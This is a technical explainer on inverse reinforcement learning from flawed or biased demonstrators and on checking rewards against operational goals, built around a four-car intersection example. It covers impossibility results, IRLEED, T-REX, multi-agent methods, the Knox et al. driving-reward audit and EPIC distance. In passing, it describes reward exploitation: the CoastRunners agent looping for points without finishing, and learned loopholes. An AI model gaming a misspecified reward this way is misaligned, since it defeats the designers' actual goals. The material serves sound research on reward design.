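| 1% | 43 |
| 5% | 7.0 |
| 7.5% | 4 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 25% | −0.19 |

The algorithm infers a negative penalty, which is a reward for colliding, whenever the drivers believe the risk is less than a third of what it really is.

A test at the same junction wouldn't reveal the error, because a car that knows the true risk and has a penalty of 43 is indifferent at a 1% risk, just like the drivers behind the hedge. But at an open junction with a one-step wait, drivers who can judge the risk correctly accept up to 1.7%. The car with the penalty of 43 accepts only up to 0.22% and holds up everyone behind it, while a car with a penalty of 0.26 accepts up to 4.4%.

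### Noise, impatience and habit

Random mistakes do little harm if the algorithm correctly accounts for how common they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars facing a 20% risk, 183 went, and an algorithm with the correct precision of 2 recovered the penalty of 4. If it assumes a precision of 4, which implies fewer mistakes, it treats the 183 as evidence that going was nearly as good as waiting and infers a penalty of 2.1. At a 1% risk, where going is the better choice, 69% of the same drivers would go. Still assuming a precision of 4, the algorithm would attribute the 31% who waited to caution and infer a penalty of about 24.

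As the driver reliability assumed in the algorithm increases, its estimates approach 0.26 and 43, the penalties at which drivers would be indifferent at these two junctions. Noise beyond the assumed level therefore makes drivers look reckless where the risk is high and timid where it is low.

These errors arise because the arrival reward is fixed at 2. If the algorithm can choose both weights, it can halve them to make up for the doubled precision. A car trained on the halved weights would still accept risks up to 7.5%.

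Rescaling the weights does not correct a wrong assumption about patience. Drivers with a discount factor of 0.90 accept a risk of up to 13.7% to avoid a five-step wait. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a penalty of about 1.3 from these drivers, and about 26 from drivers with a discount factor of 0.99. Each estimate fits the drivers' choices for a five-step wait but not for waits of other lengths. To avoid a 20-step wait, the drivers with a discount factor of 0.90 would accept a risk of up to 29%, while a car with a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 1.3 would accept up to 39%.

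Habits also look like preferences. A driver who learned to stop at every line, even when the junction is empty, gives up 0.1 in reward each time. An algorithm that assumes the driver plans well infers that stopping is itself worth at least 0.1, and cars trained on that reward will stop at empty junctions too.

Some systematic choices fit no reward function. In the Allais paradox, which Bergerson gives as an example, people first choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million, and most take the second.

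Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the values of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million to somebody who makes both popular choices. The first choice implies that $u_1 > 0.89u_1 + 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0$, or

$$0.11u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0$$

The second choice implies the opposite, so no values fit both. A noisily rational model can still fit the data by treating some of the choices as mistakes. If equally large majorities make the two popular choices, the best fit is that people are indifferent and choose at random both times, even though their choices are quite predictable. The same problem would arise when an algorithm learns from drivers who would wait a long time to remove the last 1% of risk, but hardly at all to reduce a risk from 11% to 10%.

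### Mixed skill and failed coordination

Recordings often come from people of different ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove that if each demonstrator supplies the same number of recordings and standard IRL treats them all as the work of one expert, the resulting policy earns exactly the average of the demonstrators' returns. This is because standard IRL looks for a reward whose noisily rational policy produces, on average, as much of each feature as the recordings contain. At the intersection, the trained cars arrive and collide at the same rates as the recorded drivers, so they earn the same average return. If nine drivers average 1.8 and a tenth averages −1, the trained cars will average 1.52.

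This limit applies to a policy that keeps the demonstrators' randomness. An agent that always takes the best action under the inferred reward could do better than the average driver, as long as the drivers' mistakes were random. If the drivers shared a false belief, the agent would act on that belief more consistently than they did.

Coordination can fail even when every driver is skilled, because two drivers may follow different conventions about who goes first. Suppose that car A always goes, and that car B goes in 10% of encounters because its driver thinks it has priority. For B, waiting is worth 1.8 and going leads to a collision. With a precision of 1, the choice rule gives

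$$-\hat c - 1.8 = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2, \qquad \hat c \approx 0.4$$

With the true penalty of 4, B's driver would go by mistake in only 0.3% of encounters, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of the penalty to account for the other collisions. Two drivers who keep waving each other through raise the estimate, because they seem to sacrifice a lot of time to avoid a small risk. In both cases, the mistake comes from how two reasonable policies combine, so a model of each driver's biases would not capture it.

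### Values or mistakes?

An algorithm could try to learn the drivers' mistakes along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate the two using behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and has to find the pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

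Every reward function belongs to such a pair. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. For a driver who brakes before a busy crossing, the following explanations fit equally well:

- The driver dislikes collisions and plans well.
- The driver likes collisions but always does the opposite of what would cause them.
- The driver wants nothing and brakes by reflex.
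- The driver never looks ahead, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they in fact take.

All four will always predict the same driving, but an agent trained to maximise the second driver's reward would crash on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an agent adopts, some reward function that fits the recordings makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

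Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The program for the reflex explanation has to contain the policy and little else. A realistic account of a driver's goals and biases also produces the policy, but it contains more information and so needs a longer program. The explanation that the driver likes collisions and always fails to cause them is about as simple as the explanation that the driver wants to avoid them, since reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more characters.

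This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

An observer can reduce the ambiguity that remains with a perfect demonstrator by watching it in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe may not shrink this way, because the planner is still unknown in a new environment. To make progress, the observer needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are judgements about goals or rationality that cannot be learned from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

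The problem also arises with more ordinary biases than a liking for collisions. Bergerson lists loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. If drivers weigh a collision twice as heavily as they would on calm reflection, IRL infers a penalty of 8. Someone then has to decide whether to correct the extra 4 as a mistake or respect it as a fear. A designer who writes −4 has made that decision openly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the number is right. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves mention a hand-written reward that failed in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the agent scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

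### Modelling the mistakes

If the engineer knows about a bias, correcting for it can be easy. At the junction with the hedge, the algorithm only needs to replace the true 1% with the 7.5% that the drivers believe to recover the penalty of 4.

A bias that the engineer understands can make recordings more informative. At a true risk of 20%, perfect drivers would show only that the penalty is above 0.26. Drivers who believe the risk is 7.5% split evenly between going and waiting, which fixes the penalty at 4. But the engineer has to find out what the drivers believe, perhaps by asking them, and any error there changes the inferred penalty. If a survey put the believed risk at 10%, the algorithm would infer a penalty of 2.5 instead of 4.

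Researchers call a wrong model of the demonstrator *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate analyse its effects on IRL in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

According to Bergerson, and to Armstrong and Mindermann, single-agent methods have inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that, so people abandon their own plans. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the researchers decided in advance which biases were possible, and that choice was a normative assumption.

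Groups are harder to model than single agents. Bergerson expects agents to depart further from optimal play as games become more complicated, and notes that one agent's departure can amplify another's. Most of the multi-agent methods in the review extend maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the noisily rational model, so they handle random variation better than specific biases.

Even simple noise can make inference less reliable in competitive games. In one experiment that Bergerson describes, two simulated players balanced a ball on a beam, and researchers added random errors to the recorded positions and controls. Inference remained reliable when the players cooperated and shared a single cost function. When they competed, inference got worse once the noise had more than a hundredth of the signal's power. These were measurement errors, though, and mistakes by the players might have a different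 effect.

CA-MIRL, another method in the review, models how deeply each agent reasons about the others. Agents at the lowest level are short-sighted, and agents at each higher level plan on the assumption that the others are one level below them. The method jointly infers each agent's level, its reward, and a coefficient for how closely it sticks to its best action. It does not assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, so it could in principle represent a driver who wrongly expects others to yield.

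The researchers tested CA-MIRL on simulated games and on recordings of real drivers forced to merge. Data from people are valuable because many multi-agent experiments, including those with MAMQL, use trained programs as demonstrators. CA-MIRL assumes that each driver's level stays constant, but in the recordings the levels seemed to fluctuate at the start of an encounter, while the drivers were competing for the lead. All the tests involved only two agents at a time.

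### How one agent's error reaches another's reward

In a group, misjudging one agent's behaviour also distorts the rewards inferred for the others. Suppose again that car B goes 20% of the time, so that going is worth 0.8 to car A. An algorithm that has worked out the 0.8 from A's choices, but believes that B goes 25% of the time, has to solve

$$0.75 \times 2 - 0.25\,\hat c = 0.8$$

and infers a collision penalty of 2.8 for A. If it believes that B goes 10% of the time, it infers 10. Car A has done nothing unusual in either case.

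*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general limit on such errors for two noisily rational agents. Let $\mu$ be A's policy, $\nu$ B's policy and $P$ the transition probabilities, with hats marking estimates. For A's action $a$ and B's action $b$ in state $s$, the error in A's inferred reward is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,|\ln\mu(a \mid s) - \ln\hat\mu(a \mid s)| + \gamma E_P + R_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\hat\nu)}{\nu(b \mid s)\,\hat\nu(b \mid s)}$$

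The first term on top is the error in A's policy, multiplied by $\lambda$, the inverse of the precision. $E_P$ measures the effect of errors in the transition probabilities, taking the worst case over B's actions. The last term is the largest possible reward multiplied by the *total variation distance* between B's true and estimated policies. With two actions, this distance is the error in the probability of going.

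The rarer B's action, the less certain A's inferred reward for meeting it. If B goes 20% of the time, the estimate is 25%, and everything else is exact, the numerator of the bound is $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$. When B waits, the denominator is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, so A's reward can be wrong by at most 0.33. When B goes, the denominator is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, and the limit rises to 4. The actual error of 1.2 was well within that limit, but it was in the reward for a collision, the outcome that matters most.

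More agents make this worse. The same reasoning applies to four cars if we treat the other three as a single opponent. If each of those three goes 20% of the time but the algorithm uses a figure of 25%, the denominator for a crossing where all three go is 400 times smaller than when there is only one other car and it goes.

Freihaut and Ramponi derived the limit for errors in estimating policies from data, assuming that both agents respond correctly to each other's true policies. The limit doesn't cover irrational agents, but an agent's false belief about its partner can distort the inferred reward in a similar way. If A's driver thinks that B goes only 5% of the time, the driver expects a reward of 1.7 for going. An algorithm that knows B actually goes 20% of the time, and assumes that A's driver knows this too, would infer a reward of 0.5 for colliding.

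### Ranking the demonstrations

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, report that most imitation methods still try to match their experts, but some adjust the experts' influence to allow for flawed data. To avoid treating every demonstration as a good example, someone can rank them. The T-REX algorithm then looks for a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total rewards.

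Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, set out how it works. For every pair in which recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$, a neural network adds up the rewards in each to get totals $G_j$ and $G_i$. The probability that the network assigns to the correct order is

$$\frac{e^{G_j}}{e^{G_i}+e^{G_j}}$$

Training maximizes the probability that the network assigns to the correct order across all the pairs. If the network gives a safe crossing a total of 1.2 and a collision a total of 0.7, that probability is 62%. If training widens the difference to 3, it rises to 95%.

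T-REX can learn from poor demonstrators without a model of their mistakes, because failures show what to avoid. But it needs someone who can recognise which recording is better, so the ranker's errors can distort the inferred reward in place of the driver's. Someone who ranks the drivers' decisions only by their outcomes will put a rash crossing with a 20% chance of going wrong above a careful wait four times out of five.

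The rankings may also leave out how much worse one outcome is than another. Under the written weights, crossing immediately is worth 2, crossing five steps later about 1.55, and colliding −4. The order would be the same if the collision penalty were 0.26 or 43 instead of 4, so consistent rankings of single crossings can't determine how much risk a car should accept. Training can always improve the fit by moving the totals further apart, so the final penalty depends on when training stops and on any limits on the network.

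Ranking whole batches of crossings helps to estimate the collision penalty. A person might prefer 100 slow, safe crossings to 100 immediate ones with ten collisions, but prefer the immediate crossings if there are only five collisions. These two rankings imply a penalty between about 2.5 and 7.0. But anyone who can rank the batches this way already knows a good deal about the reward they want, and could use the same rankings to write it by hand.

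Yang and colleagues apply T-REX to AI agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Recordings of successful diagnoses are scarce in this field, so they also use recordings of failed ones. They first reduce the agents' long written reasoning to a small set of states and actions. A language model can then score the recordings. Yang and colleagues say the scores need not be very precise because T-REX uses only their order, and they cite the original work on T-REX as evidence that it tolerates ranking errors.

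The framework then uses the inferred rewards to train a policy on the existing recordings, and the policy's recommendations guide the diagnostic agent, for example as additions to its prompt. Yang and colleagues report that the framework as a whole consistently improves on the original agents. Their model describes one agent's decisions at a time, so it doesn't have to divide credit for a group's success among its members. But in a multi-agent recording, the group's total may be good even though one driver was bad, because the others avoided that driver.

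### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, doesn't require rankings, but it does require a label showing who made each demonstration. It assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward $r$, and that demonstrator $i$ acts with precision $\beta_i$ on a slightly different version of it, $r + \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a personal bias. The algorithm estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together.

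The algorithm repeatedly compares each person's recorded behaviour with the behaviour the model predicts for that person. It adjusts the personal bias to reduce the difference, and adjusts the shared reward using everyone's differences, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. If the predicted behaviour earns more reward than the recorded behaviour under that person's own version of the reward, the algorithm lowers that person's precision.

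Without a further restriction, the model could set the shared reward to zero and attribute all behaviour to personal bias, so IRLEED penalises large biases. In a simplified case, suppose three equally precise drivers act as if the collision penalty were 2, 4 and 6. If the recordings fix those values and the method penalises the squares of the biases, the inferred shared penalty is their mean, 4. The method can remove biases that differ between drivers, but not a bias they all share. If a hedge makes all three overestimate the risk and act as if the penalty were 41, 43 and 45, the inferred shared penalty is 43.

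Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED on a simulated grid, with five artificial demonstrators in each data set. Over 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, its policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from standard IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but had the wrong idea of the reward. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner too often, which led standard IRL to overvalue it. IRLEED largely corrected this error.

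They also compared IRLEED with IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that MAMQL builds on, in two control tasks. The figures below show each method's return as a share of the best demonstrator's return, for demonstrators with low precision and low accuracy.

| | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator. IQ-Learn also beat the average demonstrator in both tasks, so the proof that standard IRL can do no better than average does not reliably predict how such methods perform with neural networks.

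In a test on two Atari games, adding recordings of human players to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while IQ-Learn's scores hardly changed. However, every method did badly with the human recordings alone, which Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute to differences in colour and timing between the players' screens and the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can combine mismatched sources, but gives little evidence of how well it corrects human mistakes.

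In Hopper, a task where a simulated robot learns to hop, IRLEED and IQ-Learn both learned from a mix of three recordings, one each from an expert, a partly trained program and a barely trained one. IRLEED again did better than IQ-Learn, but not as well as when it learned from the expert's recording alone. If an engineer can identify the good recordings, discarding the rest may work better than modelling their flaws.

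Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the inferred rewards themselves only on the grid, and they offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL. All their tests used a single agent. In a group, a careful driver may look imprecise because another driver is erratic, so estimates of skill would also have to account for how the other agents behave.

### Comparing experts with an equilibrium

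*Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, by Wang and Klabjan, presents a method for inferring rewards from flawed play in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The method assumes that the recorded experts play reasonably well, and looks for a reward under which their play is close to a Nash equilibrium but doesn't have to reach it.

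In their test game, two predators chase two prey. Let $v$ be the predators' return, with stars for equilibrium play under a candidate reward $R$ and $E$ for the recorded experts. The method looks for the reward that minimises

$$v(\text{predators}^*, \text{prey}^E) - v(\text{predators}^E, \text{prey}^*)$$

The first term is what perfect predators earn against the recorded prey, and the second is what the recorded predators earn against perfect prey. If predators earn 10 when both sides play the equilibrium, the first term might be 12 and the second 9, which leaves a gap of 3. The gap is zero only if neither side's mistakes lower its own reward.

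The algorithm alternates between training both sides to an equilibrium under the current reward and changing the reward to narrow the gap. A reward of zero everywhere would close the gap, so Wang and Klabjan add terms that keep the rewards varied. Another term favours higher rewards for predators when they are closer to the prey on average. The true reward depends more specifically on the distance from the most isolated prey to its nearest predator.

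Early in training, when this hint had more influence than the recordings, the prey ran to opposite corners and the predators didn't chase them properly. The predators learned to chase properly only later, so the hint alone did not produce the result. But an engineer who knew less about the game could not have given this hint.

The game takes place on a five-by-five grid and has 390,625 states. To create flawed demonstrations, Wang and Klabjan trained expert players and then randomly altered 5%, 10% or 20% of each player's moves. At 20%, all four players make their intended moves in only 41% of turns. The table shows how much worse the resulting policies did than equilibrium play, with predators first and prey second. The two older methods assume perfect experts.

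| Moves altered | Wang and Klabjan | Bayesian IRL | Decentralised IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8%, 4.4% | 24.1%, 33.5% | 197.0%, 38.9% |
| 10% | 10.3%, 6.9% | 44.3%, 33.5% | 100.0%, 41.9% |
| 20% | 13.3%, 9.3% | 68.5%, 33.0% | 200.1%, 40.9% |

The correlation between the inferred and true rewards stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 at all three error rates. With more errors, the inferred rewards covered a smaller range, much as unexpected noise makes drivers look more indifferent. This did little harm because shrinking all the rewards by the same factor leaves the best policies unchanged. Wang and Klabjan had to adapt the older methods to a game this large, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

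All the errors were random, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the experts shared a false belief. The method also requires the transition probabilities, and it relies on all equilibria of a zero-sum game having the same value, which gives a single standard for judging the experts. The two-car crossing has no such standard, because Car A earns 2 under one convention and 1.8 under the other. A driver who follows the wrong convention may look incompetent.

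## Checking a reward against the system's goals

Somebody has to decide whether a reward, handwritten or inferred, is good enough to use. They can check whether a person can read it, whether it ranks outcomes as the operator would, and whether agents trained on it meet the *operational goals*, which are the measured outcomes the operator is responsible for, such as collisions per 10,000 crossings. A reward can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. A reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for colliding is easy to read, but agents maximizing it would take risks that few operators would accept. A reward with better weights could still produce cars that collide because they learned different conventions about who goes first.

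### Reading the reward

How easy a reward is to read depends on its form, not on whether it was written by hand or inferred. If an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm returns one weight for arriving and one for colliding, an engineer can read them as easily as if a colleague had picked them. A handwritten reward with 40 terms is much harder to read, since 780 pairs of terms could interact. Even a reward with three terms can mislead a reader. Suppose a designer subtracts 4 for a collision, 1 for damage to the car and 0.5 for stopping abruptly. Most collisions involve all three, so their total penalty is 5.5 rather than the 4 assigned to a collision.

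Villin and Dimitrakakis infer rewards in a form that is easy to read. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ has the reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself and $\lambda_i$ is its level of altruism. With four cars at the intersection, a level of 0.6 means that a driver counts each other car's reward at a fifth of its own. At a level of 0 the driver ignores the others, and at −0.6 the driver would accept a small delay in order to hold somebody up. An operator could see this from a single number. The price is a strong assumption about people, because the model gives each driver the same attitude towards everyone and supposes that drivers know what the others want.

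A reward that is easy to read may be hard to learn from. Devidze studies rewards that are sparse, with nonzero values in few situations, but also informative, so that the agent learns quickly. These two aims conflict in the intersection example. The original reward is simple but gives an untrained car very little feedback, while potential-based shaping adds a value to almost every move.

Devidze's method searches for the most informative reward within a limited form. In one test, the form is a small decision tree that checks conditions such as whether the agent has picked up a key. A later version adapts the reward to the agent's current policy, so agents that start out differently receive different rewards. Each reward may be readable, but a reviewer would have to read a series of them for every agent. The method also relies on an expert who already has the best policy and its values, which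 nobody has for a new junction.

### Asking what the reward would trade

Break-even questions are a good first check because they need no training. The earlier calculation compared going now with waiting five steps, and gave a limit of 7.5%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare driving with not driving at all. They look for the probability of success $p$ at which a reward is indifferent between a risky trip and staying parked. At the intersection, staying parked earns 0, so without discounting

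$$2p - 4(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Any car that crashes on fewer than a third of its trips therefore scores higher under this reward than a car that never leaves. Knox and colleagues convert such results into distances. If a trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, two successful trips and one crash make 2.5 km per collision. An operator with no opinion on whether −4 is the right penalty will still have one on whether 2.5 km per collision is acceptable.

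Knox and colleagues also suggest stating every outcome in money, so that the terms add up without arbitrary weights. Governments already do this for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million in 2020. Converting to money can also help check an existing reward. If each step lasts one second and an hour of a passenger's time is worth \$20, a five-step wait costs about 3 cents. The intersection reward penalizes a collision about 13 times as much as that wait, which implies that a collision costs about 37 cents.

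Next, the designer can ask operators to rank sample recordings without seeing the rewards, and compare their ranking with the ranking by total reward. In one recording, the four cars arrive at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. In another, three cars arrive at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth waits until step 15. The cars' discounted rewards total 6.23 in the first recording and 6.35 in the second, so the second ranks higher by reward. An operator who dislikes leaving one car stranded would rank the first higher, and this disagreement suggests that the designer forgot a term.

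Rankings can also expose a poor choice of measurement. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a taxi for the share of its route that it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the second. A disagreement like this proves that the reward has a flaw, but it shows how serious the flaw is only when people strongly prefer one recording to the other.

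### Checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these in detail, usually with help from the authors, and could calculate the value of whole trips for nine.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes |
| Wrong order of preference | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
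| Too much risk | 9 of 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Learned loopholes | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

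The shaping terms encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight of the 13 publications that used shaping, and none of the eight discussed whether its shaping was safe.

A reward that gives points for progress can easily score a crash above never leaving. A car that gets 10 points for covering half the route and loses 5 for crashing scores higher than one that never left. The two rewards that passed this test failed the next, which compared the number of crashes each allowed with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still count as acceptable.

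Some of these comparisons are harsh. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. The sample contains only research papers, so it isn't clear whether companies' own rewards are better.

A realistic collision penalty might teach untrained cars never to move. Knox and colleagues say a designer can avoid this by starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the cars improve. In either case, the final reward has the right tolerance for risk.

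These results support part of the argument for written rewards. Because the terms and weights were explicit, outsiders could find the faults with simple arithmetic, without training any agents. But the faults were published, so a readable reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) still lists the lack of robust metrics for evaluating rewards as one of the field's difficulties.

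### Training new agents

A reward may weigh every outcome correctly and still be impossible to learn from, so the engineer has to train new agents on it. At the intersection, the engineer starts four cars with random policies, repeats the training several times, and watches for odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest editing a suspicious recording as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. For example, if two cars keep yielding to each other, the engineer can edit the recording so that one of them goes. If the original has the higher return, the reward has a loophole.

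A hand-written reward comes without an agent, so any agent used to check it has to be trained on it. IRL usually produces an agent along with the reward, and an engineer may mistake that agent's good driving for evidence that the reward is good. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested several learned rewards by training new agents on them in a simulated maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They did this first in the original maze and then in one with the wall in a different place. All the figures below are returns under the true reward.

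| Training reward | Agent from the inference | New agent, same maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons of recordings | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents trained with adversarial IRL did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same inferred rewards did very badly, even in the same maze. Yu and colleagues extended this single-agent method to groups. The method trains the reward and the policy together, so by the end the reward has mostly been trained to distinguish expert behaviour from near-expert behaviour. A new agent starts by doing things that neither the expert nor the trained agent would do, and the reward may be quite wrong for those. Similarly, untrained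 cars would stop in the middle of the junction or turn across one another, which no recorded driver did.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They gave a simulated robot arm a known reward for its task, such as reaching past a wall, and inferred a second reward for how the arm should move. In one version, the expert moved its hand at a particular speed. The agent trained during the inference learned to match that speed, but a new agent trained with the inferred reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. The inferred reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

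Inferred rewards worked better on new problems when the demonstrations were more varied. When Glazer and colleagues used demonstrations of one task with five targets, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on other targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. They then inferred one shared reward from six tasks with five targets each. On a task not included in the demonstrations, that reward had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. A new agent using it averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent without it.

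Glazer and colleagues believe that using demonstrations from several tasks keeps the algorithm from treating the peculiarities of one task as the goal. An engineer who wants to infer considerate driving might therefore record a roundabout, a merge and a T-junction as well as the intersection. However, their experiments involved a single robot and very simple habits, and the demonstrators were programs.

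### Changing the partners and counting the results

Agents that train together may depend on each other's habits. The engineer can test for this by training two groups separately and then swapping some of their members, or by adding a driver who always goes first. This check is especially important for IRL because Fu and colleagues found that naively inferred rewards can fail with new players.

Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked two at a time. They inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef in a pair with an agent whose altruism they could set. When the inference used recordings of all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner trained on the true rewards.

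They also fitted MAMQL to recordings of a single pair, using the same readable form of reward. Raising the agent's altruism then did not help the remaining chef and sometimes did harm. Suppose a chef blocks the cooking pot out of spite, and the algorithm infers that this chef enjoys standing there. An altruistic partner would leave the chef at the pot, and no soup would get made. The error in the remaining chef's results was 0.45 with MAMQL and 0.025 with Villin and Dimitrakakis' method, where 1 is the error expected from guessing. Their own method had an error of 0.33 when it was also limited to one pair, so most of the improvement came from using recordings of different pairs. The altruism level was readable in all these rewards, but only the test with a partner showed whether it measured altruism.

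The last check is to measure the operational goals directly, because the average reward can hide a failure. If a car that goes at once has a 1% chance of colliding, its average reward falls only from 2 to 1.94, which is still 97% of the maximum. But a 1% chance means about 100 collisions per 10,000 crossings. If the operator's limit is 1 per 10,000, the cars need to complete about 30,000 crossings without a collision before the operator can be 95% confident that they meet it.

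One measurement is rarely enough to show whether a system meets its goals. California requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues point out, a cautious safety driver makes that figure worse while preventing collisions. At the intersection, the operator could count collisions and hard stops, and measure the average crossing time and the longest wait. Recording the average reward too helps locate a fault. If that average is near its maximum but the cars collide too often, more training won't help.

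### Why inferred rewards are harder to check

All these checks also work on an inferred reward, and Knox and colleagues recommend theirs as a partial evaluation of one. But when the reward is a neural network, the engineer has no list of terms to suggest what to test. The engineer can check its score for a crossing that takes 15 steps, but is unlikely to think of every strange situation in which it might give a high score.

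Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't show that a reward matches the system's goals. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and an algorithm that infers the order A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward will correctly go to A until A becomes unavailable, and then it will choose C, the worst option. At the intersection, a reward might correctly rank crossing safely first but rank a collision above waiting, so cars would drive well while the road was clear but crash instead of waiting when it wasn't.

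An alternative is to compare the inferred reward with the true one, for example by summing the squared differences between them. This requires the true reward, which the engineer doesn't have. It also penalises differences that don't matter, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Weights of 20 and −40 lead a car to the same best policy as 2 and −4, but the squared error between them is 1,620. Weights of 0.02 and −0.04 differ from −0.02 and 0.04 by a squared error of only 0.008, although the second pair rewards collisions.

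Gleave and colleagues designed the *EPIC distance* (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore harmless differences. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a state chosen independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. Raising the potential of state $s$ by 1 lowers the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by 1. It also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the result stays the same. The other terms do the same for $s'$ and remove any constant.

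EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the correlation, so the distance between rewards of 2 and −4 and rewards of 20 and −40 is 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this kind of measure a pseudometric, because two different reward functions can have a distance of 0.

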